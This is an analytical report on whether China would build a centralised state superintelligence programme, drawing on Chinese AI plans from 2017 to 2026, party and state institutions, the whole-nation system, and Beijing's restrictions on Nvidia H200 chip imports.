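# Would China build a centralised superintelligence programme? Chinese AI policy, chips, past projects and Western restraint

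## What a centralised programme would be, and who in China would decide on one

China ranks second to the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek build most of its leading models and compete hard, while the state supplies money, research institutes and rules. Much Western AI policy rests on guesses about whether the Chinese leadership would replace that arrangement with a single state-run effort to build superintelligence, and what it would do if Western laboratories or governments slowed their own work.

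Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Western restraint means Western laboratories or governments deliberately slowing frontier AI development (work on the most capable models), whether alone or under an agreement.

Official vocabulary is a poor guide to which of these a government means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A planner who uses it may only mean a model that handles many kinds of task. The word "superintelligence" has become even looser. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported in September that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed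 to use it as a name for AI in general.

People in the West cite fear of a Chinese programme to argue for a Western one and against slowing down. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The same year, when California considered a bill to make developers test powerful models before release, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Such claims have gone beyond the evidence before. According to a New Yorker report retold by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was a sales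 pitch. We can learn little about China in 2026 from that episode, but a Western pause is much riskier if Beijing has a programme or would start one.

### Five criteria

Hastings-Woodhouse writes about an American project, but her description also applies to China. She considers a case in which the US government moves AGI development into one project under its direct control, and notes that the president might do this without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 might let him direct the supply of chips so that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Ownership is therefore a weak test of whether a programme is centralised. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly argues that what matters is who holds the models and who has the final say over their use and release, and that formal seizure is only the most extreme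 of many forms of state control.

A Chinese effort would have to meet five criteria to count as a centralised superintelligence programme:

1. A named goal: the Party leadership has decided, in public or in secret, that the country will build superintelligence.
2. One command: a single body can give orders on the matter to ministries and companies alike.
3. Pooled compute: that body controls the bulk of the country's best AI chips and can refuse them to everyone else. (Compute is the processing power that it takes to train and run AI models.)
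4. Pooled staff: the leading researchers work for the programme, under secrecy.
5. No rivals: the state has closed competing frontier efforts or turned them into suppliers.

Much of what the Chinese state does for AI only superficially resembles a centralised programme. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists the subsidies, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for cheap computing time, and state-backed laboratories in several cities. Beijing is also building a national network to pool computing resources across public and private data centres. This network serves many users, whereas a centralised programme would reserve the capacity for one, though the network might make it easier to requisition capacity later. Chinese computing facilities ran at 71.4 per cent of capacity in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026).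 A crash programme short of chips would probably not leave so much capacity idle, although the figure covers facilities of every quality.

Regulation lets the state block a model's release but does not prescribe what developers build. By late July 2026, the city of Beijing alone had completed filings for 259 large models, a number consistent with a crowded market.

A state-backed laboratory also differs from a centralised programme. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the support of the city government and two national ministries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. But it has no known authority over Alibaba's chips or DeepSeek's engineers, and its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI.

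The cases in between are harder to classify. Beijing can license a private laboratory, place Party officials inside it, ration its chips and tell it what to do, all "without changing the nameplate on the door", as The Cairo Review puts it. A programme could therefore take shape without an announcement or a change of ownership, which is why the criteria cover orders, chips and people.

### From the Politburo to the provinces

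A decision this important would start at the top of the Communist Party. Asia Society places the 24-member Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee, which Xi Jinping heads, above every other body in technology policy. These leaders usually set a broad direction through speeches, study sessions and five-year plans.

Party commissions then turn the direction into priorities. The obvious one for a research programme is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023. Naughton (2023) reads that reform as Xi's attempt to impose more centralised and more security-driven direction on Chinese science after years of bottom-up experiment. Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member who trained as an engineer, chairs the commission. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, used provincial notices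 to work out what it does. It seems to meet every quarter, and it approves new laboratories and national "megaprojects", such as one for deep-earth exploration. Goodrich found almost no public mention of the commission in connection with AI or semiconductors, and assumes that it works on both in private.

Below the commissions, the State Council (China's cabinet) issues the major plans and the ministries carry them out. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide of 2026 to this bureaucracy, divides the work roughly as follows:

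- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, coordinates AI policy across ministries under an arrangement that Beijing never made public. It also leads AI Plus, the 2025 policy to spread AI through the economy.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the office of Ding's commission, advises the leadership on long-term trends and funds large national projects.
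- The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces the binding rules on AI, including registration and testing before release. It answers to a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing models for cyber vulnerabilities.

None of these bodies is known to have authority over all the others, and their reporting lines lead to several different leaders. As far as outsiders can tell, no single command exists yet. To create one, the Standing Committee would have to put one body above the rest or set up a new one.

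Local governments do much of the spending. Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that central and local initiatives drew in ministries, local governments and technology firms after the State Council issued its first national AI plan in 2017. Provinces and cities compete for companies. Anhui, an inland province, for example, co-hosted a national "general AI" contest for 2023 that attracted more than 300 teams, and some winners could collect subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have each written "global AI competitiveness" into their plans for 2026 to 2030.

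This rivalry spreads a technology fast and wastes a lot of money. On 9 October 2026 the Party and the cabinet warned officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors and threatened to hold them to account for large losses (The Business Times, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, 2026). A superintelligence programme would need to concentrate chips and talent, so someone would have to take them away from local governments that had paid to attract them.

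### The whole-nation system, old and new

The Party has a method for overriding such interests, which it calls the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*). The state concentrates its own resources and those of companies and researchers on one strategic goal. Under Mao, a Central Special Commission used this system to build nuclear weapons and missiles. The leadership revived the idea around 2019 as rivalry with Washington grew. In September 2022, Xi chaired the meeting that adopted a guideline on it, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving system for achieving breakthroughs in core technologies* (2022).

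The "new" version relies partly on markets. The state picks the mission, while private firms, universities and investors compete to carry it out. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes firms as co-creators of national strategy. In a 2024 brief, IGCC, a University of California institute, and MERICS, a German think tank on China, compare the arrangement to the country's Olympic programme. Many athletes train and compete locally, officials select the best in several rounds, and medals show whether the selection worked. Export sales serve the same purpose for companies. Under this model, the state would tolerate rival AI laboratories for years and concentrate resources only once it could see a winner.

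It is doubtful how much concentration happens in practice. IGCC and MERICS found no public evidence of a shortlist of top priorities, and scholars who tried to reconstruct one arrived at about 50 technologies, far too many to concentrate on. IGCC and MERICS also conclude that the method works best where China can emulate something that already exists, such as atomic bombs, navigation satellites or high-speed rail. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there is nothing to copy yet. That would change if an American laboratory built it first or came visibly close. According to The Cairo Review, an American leap of that kind is among the events most likely to push Beijing towards direct control of Chinese laboratories.

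The October 2026 guidelines call for using the new system to speed up "landmark products". They also promote AI-enabled phones and humanoid robots, so a reference to the new system is not by itself a sign of a centralised programme.

### Racing or diffusion

People who follow Chinese AI policy read Beijing's aims in two ways. One is that China is racing to reach AGI, and then superintelligence, ahead of the United States or close behind it. Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has gone from a distant research prospect to an explicit policy goal since 2017, and that the Party sees frontier breakthroughs and diffusion (the spread of AI into ordinary use) as two parts of one strategy. Some of its evidence consists of local plans and contests with "general AI" in the title, where the loose Chinese term is most likely to mislead. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research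 centre, suggests a variant of this reading, in which Chinese state scientists may be seeking AGI by a different route, through AI agents that learn by interacting with real surroundings. If that worked with far fewer chips, pooled compute would matter less than most Western analysts assume.

On the diffusion reading, the leadership mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in September 2025, saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project and reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent. Some of those advisers may have changed their minds after a year of fast progress. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions who do talk about AGI. VandeHei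 (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials intent on domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The sources for this reading are somewhat less independent than they look, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article.

Both readings predict heavy spending on adoption, so that spending doesn't help us choose between them. Choices where the two aims conflict, and where Beijing gives something up to pursue the one it prefers, are better evidence. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for aims inferred from such choices rather than from an actor's words.

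| Conduct | What the racing reading predicts | What the diffusion reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Deadlines and money for frontier capability | Targets for adoption; AGI as something to explore |
| Chips | Beijing takes every strong chip it can get and steers them to a few laboratories | Beijing accepts a slower frontier for the sake of its own chip industry and broad access |
| Laboratories | Officials gather researchers, impose secrecy and merge rivals | Many firms compete, publish and sell, within political limits |
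| Western restraint | Beijing uses the pause to catch up or pull ahead | Beijing gives up little by slowing too, if the terms do not lock it into second place |

These predictions are rough, because a government that was racing but expected AGI in fifteen years might refuse foreign chips today in order to have its own factories in time. A country that is behind has reason to keep going under either reading. Racing also doesn't require centralisation, since the United States has raced through competing private companies. A centralised programme is possible if the racing reading is right, but would have little purpose if the diffusion reading is.

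### What outsiders can see

Much of the Chinese system is hidden from the public. More than a year passed before the public learned that Ding Xuexiang led the Central Science and Technology Commission. State media named him only in June 2024, as Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Beijing has never published its science and technology plan for 2021 to 2035, and Goodrich expects it never will. Sheehan, who has studied this bureaucracy for years, calls parts of his own map of it "(informed) speculation" and cannot confirm how the planning commission coordinates the ministries, or how well.

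Silence about a decision to build superintelligence is therefore weak evidence that nobody has made one. The leadership could set the goal and appoint someone to run the programme in secret, but it would have more trouble hiding the transfer of chips and researchers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies need chips to make the models that developers download worldwide. If the state took those chips and moved the researchers into a secret programme, the companies would release fewer models and their customers would ask why.

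## What Beijing's AI plans ask for, 2017 to 2026

The Chinese leadership could keep a decision to build superintelligence secret, but it has to make most of its AI goals public because thousands of officials and companies need to hear about them before they can act. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, calls the resulting documents "call-and-response" policies. The leadership names a technology as a priority, often in grand terms, and ministries, provinces, universities and investors respond with projects. Officials who take part can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. After the AI plan of 2017, for example, the Party chief of a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund, and a district police bureau in Beijing bought software for tracking people on camera.

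These plans contain few binding orders and rarely include a budget. Officials read them to learn what will earn them credit, so the wording matters even where it isn't binding.

### The plan of 2017

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Chinese AI was to keep pace with the best in the world by 2020, and some Chinese technologies were to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, which was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

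A leading group on science reform was to coordinate the work, and the Ministry of Science and Technology was to open an office to advance it. Companies would choose their own technical approaches. The State Council listed existing government funds, venture capital and joint public-private finance as sources of funding but did not specify an amount.

The plan did include one central research project. Under a scheme called "1 + N", the government would start a new AI "megaproject" on basic theory and shared technology and add AI work to existing national projects. On paper, the megaproject was the closest thing to a state-run AI programme, but the government spent only about $300 million on it and divided the money among dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter that staged a debate on Beijing's intentions in early 2025.

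English translations of the plan differ on whether it mentions AGI. The Chinese text includes *tongyong rengong zhineng*, now the usual Chinese term for AGI, in a list of research topics under "big data intelligence", the first of eight fields of theory. DigiChina translated the term as "common AI", and the Jamestown Foundation as "general artificial intelligence". In a bolder line, the State Council called for systems that combine people and machines, and whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It gave no date or funding figure for either ambition.

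### General AI reaches the Politburo

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence". According to ChinaTalk, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. Party media usually explain such announcements afterwards, and a couple of months later a *People's Daily* article that cited the meeting contrasted AI built for one task with general-purpose AI that can do many. It described the second kind as still in its early stages. Developing general-purpose AI in this sense is a more modest goal than building a machine that outthinks people.

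The bureaucracy's response was modest. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made general AI a theme of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. It wanted data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The city of Beijing went further in May 2023, issuing measures to pool computing power from several clouds, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

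In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. Its chairman called large models a pillar of national security and counted computing centres among his priorities. But the money was also meant for robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks tend to avoid speculative research.

The Politburo returned to AI in April 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model had shown that a Chinese company could come close to the American frontier. Xi wanted companies to drive innovation, and he wanted officials to use tools such as tax breaks, government purchasing and open access to research facilities. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) notes that the state broadcaster urged an "application-oriented approach" in its headline. The Jamestown Foundation quotes other parts of the session, in which Xi told his colleagues to "seize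 the decisive opportunity" and asked for advances in basic theory, and for hardware and software under Chinese control. Jamestown considers this a tacit endorsement of AGI, though none of the passages quoted in either source mentions the term.

### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council sent every province and ministry its "opinions" (a form of directive) on AI Plus. The document sets targets for the adoption rate of AI agents and "new-generation intelligent terminals", such as AI phones, connected cars and robots, to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and society". The six target fields are science, industry, consumption, social welfare, governance and international cooperation. The applications range from farm drones to AI teachers and emotional companionship, according to the translation by Geopolitechs,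 a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

The State Council covered frontier research further down, among the measures to support all this. It asked for work on basic theory, more efficient training, Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters. It also wanted computing power to be "universally accessible", which is hard to reconcile with reserving the best chips for one project. It said the money should come from state capital and "patient" private investors, but again gave no total.

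Sheehan notes that the document does not mention AGI as the cause of any of these changes and gives frontier development relatively little space. It does include a sentence on limiting job losses, which was the highest-level Chinese statement on that risk he had seen. This suggests that the planners were thinking about the effects of ordinary automation.

### What 70 per cent would mean

An adoption rate has to be a share of something, and the State Council did not specify what. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses a term that means roughly "rate of widespread use", with no denominator. Geopolitechs takes the target to mean 70 per cent of people. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, takes the later one to mean a share of the economy, as does VandeHei. Statisticians could measure it in at least three ways:

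- People: the share of the population that regularly uses an AI assistant or device. A survey could establish this.
- Firms: the share of companies and public bodies in the six fields that use AI in their work. A firm in which one clerk consults a chatbot would count as much as an automated factory.
- Devices: the share of phones, computers and cars with AI built in. This number would rise as people replaced their old phones, whether or not they used the new features.

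China could meet the target on one measure and miss it badly on another. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, thinks output per worker in each industry would be a better test than the number of installed robots. She and Sheehan both regard the percentages mainly as signals to officials and firms. The target's vagueness may suit those officials, because they can pick whichever measure makes them look successful.

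Critics also doubt that real adoption can spread so fast. AI Plus is modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign that helped spread mobile payments, food delivery and ride-hailing. Singer points out that those technologies already worked and that companies mostly needed cash to sign up users. By contrast, a hospital that wants to rely on AI needs months or years of development to fit it to the hospital's records, procedures and legal duties.

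Money was also scarcer than in 2015. Sheehan cites estimates that government revenue fell from about 25 per cent of GDP that year to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, and that investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. He tempers his pessimism by noting that rich places such as Shanghai and Shenzhen can still pay for trials, and that private firms may copy whatever turns out to be profitable.

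The financial part of this argument is now dated. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reports that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Several chipmakers and two AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had also raised money on the stock market. It is still difficult to fit AI into a hospital or a factory.

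### Xi's warning and the Five-Year Plan

At his first formal meeting with ministers in January 2026, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution. He urged a "whole-of-nation" approach to bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). He also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, which had already left data centres with idle computing power, and told officials to adapt AI to local conditions instead of imposing it uniformly. TechRadar took its account from another outlet, so the wording may not be exact.

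Xi evidently thinks that AI is historically important and that the state can concentrate resources on it. But the bottlenecks he wanted to remove were in domestic technology generally, and a leader planning one overriding AI project would have little reason to tell each province to take its own approach. His warning on spending could serve either aim, since curbing wasteful local data centres would also leave more chips for a national programme.

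The national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, that March. Writing for DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Janes, a defence publisher, says it also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which includes AI and unmanned systems.

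The 15th Five-Year Plan gives AGI half a sentence. After encouraging work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, it asks the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The post suggests that planners who give the subject so little room in a 140-page document may not understand what it means. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true if the "common AI" of 2017 doesn't count. The city of Beijing had already promised to "explore" paths to general AI in May 2023, nearly three years earlier.

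The government's annual work report, which came out at the same time and covers the year's tasks, did not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, infers that officials see AGI as worth pursuing over several years but not urgent in 2026.

Much of the practical content concerns computing power. The planners want to keep building the national computing network and to have the government buy computing services. They also propose to explore building "ultra-large" clusters, which could serve either a frontier project or many ordinary users. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government tenders. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for chip companies.

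The plan gives private companies a larger role in national decisions on technology. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, told DigiChina that it also gives leading firms more freedom to choose their technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. Putting AI research under a single command would mean taking those choices away from them.

### Grading the 2017 goals

Enough time has passed to grade the first two sets of goals in the 2017 plan.

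| Goal | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: keep pace with the world's best | By Singer's figures, Chinese start-ups went from 11 per cent of global AI equity funding in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, but the best chips still came from abroad | Partly met |
| 2025: lead the world in some technologies | The Wire China credits Chinese developers with setting the global standard for open models; DigiChina has robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones by early 2026 | Met |
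| 2025: major breakthroughs in basic theory | VandeHei still puts the best Chinese models about half a year behind American ones in September 2026 | Doubtful |
| 2025: AI as the main force behind industrial upgrading | In 2025 the State Council set 2030 as the date for AI to become an "important engine" of growth | Missed |
| 2025: first laws and safety checks | Binding rules and compulsory registration existed, but no general AI law | Mostly met |
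| Both dates: size of the industry | The total depends on which firms officials count as "core" | No grade |

The third grade is the least certain, because a country can trail in models and still produce good theory. The fourth is clearer, since the State Council in effect postponed an economic goal by five years and softened its wording.

It is hard to know how much the plan contributed to the successes. DeepSeek, for instance, got its funding from its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer. Sheehan, who was in China at the time and talked to founders and investors, believes the plan brought a surge of start-ups and research, but he concedes that officials sometimes claim credit for what was happening anyway.

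### Does policy aim at AGI?

In the Jamestown Foundation article, Matthew Johnson argues that Beijing would treat frontier research and diffusion as one strategy because widespread use brings in revenue and keeps the public satisfied, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. A plan full of applications therefore doesn't prove that Beijing has given up on AGI. The sequence of documents gives his argument some support, since general AI rose from an item in a research list to a Politburo statement and then, five months after his article, to the Five-Year Plan.

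However, Johnson reads too much into individual texts. He says the State Council urged companies in 2025 to adopt operating logics "rooted in general intelligence", where the Geopolitechs translation has "AI-centric". He also claims that AI Plus effectively made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but its numerical targets are for the adoption of devices and agents. He quotes the Chinese term for AGI from the 2017 plan, then writes that policy in those years stopped short of using it.

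Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in The Wire China that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target, and that it was unclear whether they even saw it as desirable. The half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan changes that assessment only slightly. The numerical targets are for adoption, as is most of the detail in AI Plus. Open talk of superintelligence comes from company heads, such as Alibaba's chief executive, who called it the "ultimate goal" in September 2025.

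Beijing does want frontier research, very large clusters and its own advanced chips, so the diffusion reading can also go too far. Chorzempa told DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan borrows military language about storming fortified positions, and that its drafters want to win the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* puts diffusion first among its takeaways, but even it contrasts diffusion only with an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

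CSET analysts searched Chinese and English databases for scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 to see what Chinese researchers were doing. They kept 850 papers on topics they considered precursors to AGI, such as common-sense reasoning, learning from a few examples and brain-like chips. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, concentrated most heavily in Beijing. The analysts concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

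The papers show that the research exists, but they are weaker evidence that it is a priority, because the analysts were looking for such work and discarded thousands of papers on routine applications, which they acknowledge outnumbered the rest. Scientists in America and Europe also study most of these topics. The 2,000 people publishing this work do so in open journals, which is very different from a secret programme with pooled staff.

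CSET also reads the 2017 plan as calling general AI a key to dominating the field and gaining a "first-mover advantage". In the DigiChina translation, "first-mover advantage" refers to AI as a whole.

The range of topics in the CSET papers suggests that Chinese scientists are trying several routes to AGI. Much of the work drew on brain science, and the study did not focus particularly on large language models. In the later AI Plus plan, the State Council also asks for "multi-path" exploration of model designs, and the Five-Year Plan lists robots and swarms of cooperating systems alongside agents. Planners would have less reason to support several approaches if they were confident that scaling up language models would produce superintelligence.

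The targets and funding in these texts support the diffusion reading. The texts also show that AGI has become a more respectable research aim since 2017, but no plan gives it a deadline, a budget or a body responsible for delivering it. The leadership does not publicly name superintelligence as a national goal in any of them, so they do not meet the first of the five criteria for a centralised programme.

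### How much silence proves

A secret programme would not appear in a public plan. The China analyst Julian Gewirtz has suggested that the talk of applications might be meant to hide work on AGI, and Sheehan can't rule this out. The unpublished science and technology plan for 2021 to 2035 would be an obvious place to put such a goal.

Public plans that don't mention a secret programme are only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose you initially think there is a 10 per cent chance of one, and that a government with such a programme would leave it out of its public plans nine times in ten, while a government without one would have nothing to mention. Finding no mention should then lower your estimate to about 9 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the result will be similar whenever secrecy is likely.

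The silence on AGI is better evidence against an open national campaign. If Xi wanted provinces, banks and private investors to invest heavily in AGI, he would have to tell them to, as the State Council did with AI in 2017. Officials who follow the current signals will earn credit for putting AI agents in factories and hospitals.

Against the smoke-screen theory, Sheehan argues that AI Plus will be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise its scarce money, chips, talent and bureaucratic energy. A cover story would not normally need so many resources. His argument is strongest against a programme big enough to need most of the country's chips. A smaller one, with a few hundred researchers and a modest cluster, could run alongside AI Plus without diverting much from it.

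## Why Beijing turned away Nvidia chips its companies wanted

For most of 2026, the Chinese government kept out Nvidia chips that its AI companies wanted to buy and that Washington was willing to let them have. This left companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance short of computing power, so the decision helps show how much Beijing would give up for faster progress in frontier AI.

### What the chips do and what Washington restricts

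Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training data well. This takes so much arithmetic that developers split the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. A good training chip therefore needs fast memory and fast links to other chips as well as fast arithmetic. Running a finished model (inference) is easier to divide into small separate jobs, and weaker chips can do much of it.

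Nvidia's H200 is good at both. The company has since released a faster generation, Blackwell, but Chinese chips still couldn't match the H200 in November 2026, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The H200 is also appealing because most Chinese developers already write their programs for Nvidia's software.

In October 2022 the United States first restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits, and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. But *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in Business Standard, describes a large gap in these rules. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule written under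 President Biden. For the next 18 months, a data centre in Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence and rent them to a Chinese company.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20, a much weaker chip, to comply with the tightened rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China anyway, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

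By then Beijing had its own objections. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to ask whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

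That month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He blamed American policy and did not mention Beijing's part in the fall.

Turning down the H20 did little harm to China's frontier AI development, because the chip was too slow to be attractive for training. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

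### The H200 in 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese officials held emergency meetings. The planning commission and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would need and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. One proposal would have made companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200.

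Washington's formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express (2026) lists its conditions, which included:

- a limit on exports to China of half the quantity that American customers received;
- independent testing of the chips in the United States;
- checks on the buyers;
- a 25 per cent tariff on chips passing through the country on their way to China.

That month, Reuters reported that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). Either the report was premature or Beijing reversed its decision. By May, about ten Chinese companies had American clearance, but none had received a chip.

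Beijing loosened its position in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of Nvidia chips for training if they explained why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. For inference, the companies were to favour Chinese processors. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

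By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 of the up to 100,000 chips the US allowed each to buy, the Financial Times reported. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, and regulators told companies they could use the chips in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border (The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026)). Neither company had a data centre in Hong Kong. According to James, the planning commission approved each purchase individually.

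Most of this comes from unnamed sources. The firmest confirmation is Nvidia's August filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing. In it, Nvidia attributes restrictions on some H200 sales to the Chinese government (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)).

On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The figure came from two people familiar with the matter. By then Beijing had let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each but had not approved large-scale imports.

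Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors this on 17 November but gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, after reports of an affair with a Chinese executive who, according to US officials, had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency. The board reinstated him after 11 days, and on 1 December he defended sales to China before Congress.

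Two days after Kress's announcement, Republicans in Congress published the licensing records. Exporters had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The total includes a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. Washington had approved more than four times as many chips as Beijing reportedly planned to allow in.

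### What the companies did instead

Chinese companies kept looking for chips wherever they could get them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The orders came to over $35 billion at list price, or almost $12,000 a card. Buyers often order more than they need when they expect a shortage, so real demand may be lower.

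Prices on the unofficial market also rose steeply. By the end of October a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. The asking price for a Blackwell server was over 20 million yuan. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports an actual purchase from that month, in which a university listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The dealer's H200 server works out at more than 750,000 yuan per chip, though it also contains other expensive parts.

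Some of the buyers have military ties. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which does defence research and is on an American trade blacklist, bought six Nvidia A100 chips in May 2023, after Washington had banned their sale to China. Such purchases are politically embarrassing, but they provide far too few chips to train a frontier model.

Smugglers handle much larger volumes. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Bloomberg found financial records of Blackwell equipment in a Shanghai data centre, including a 72-chip rack that one company had pledged as security for a 96 million yuan loan (GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*). It is not known how the equipment reached the data centre.

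Huang had long denied that such diversion took place. According to a Democratic congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he admitted behind closed doors on 1 December that it did, but the committee's own press release says he refused to answer.

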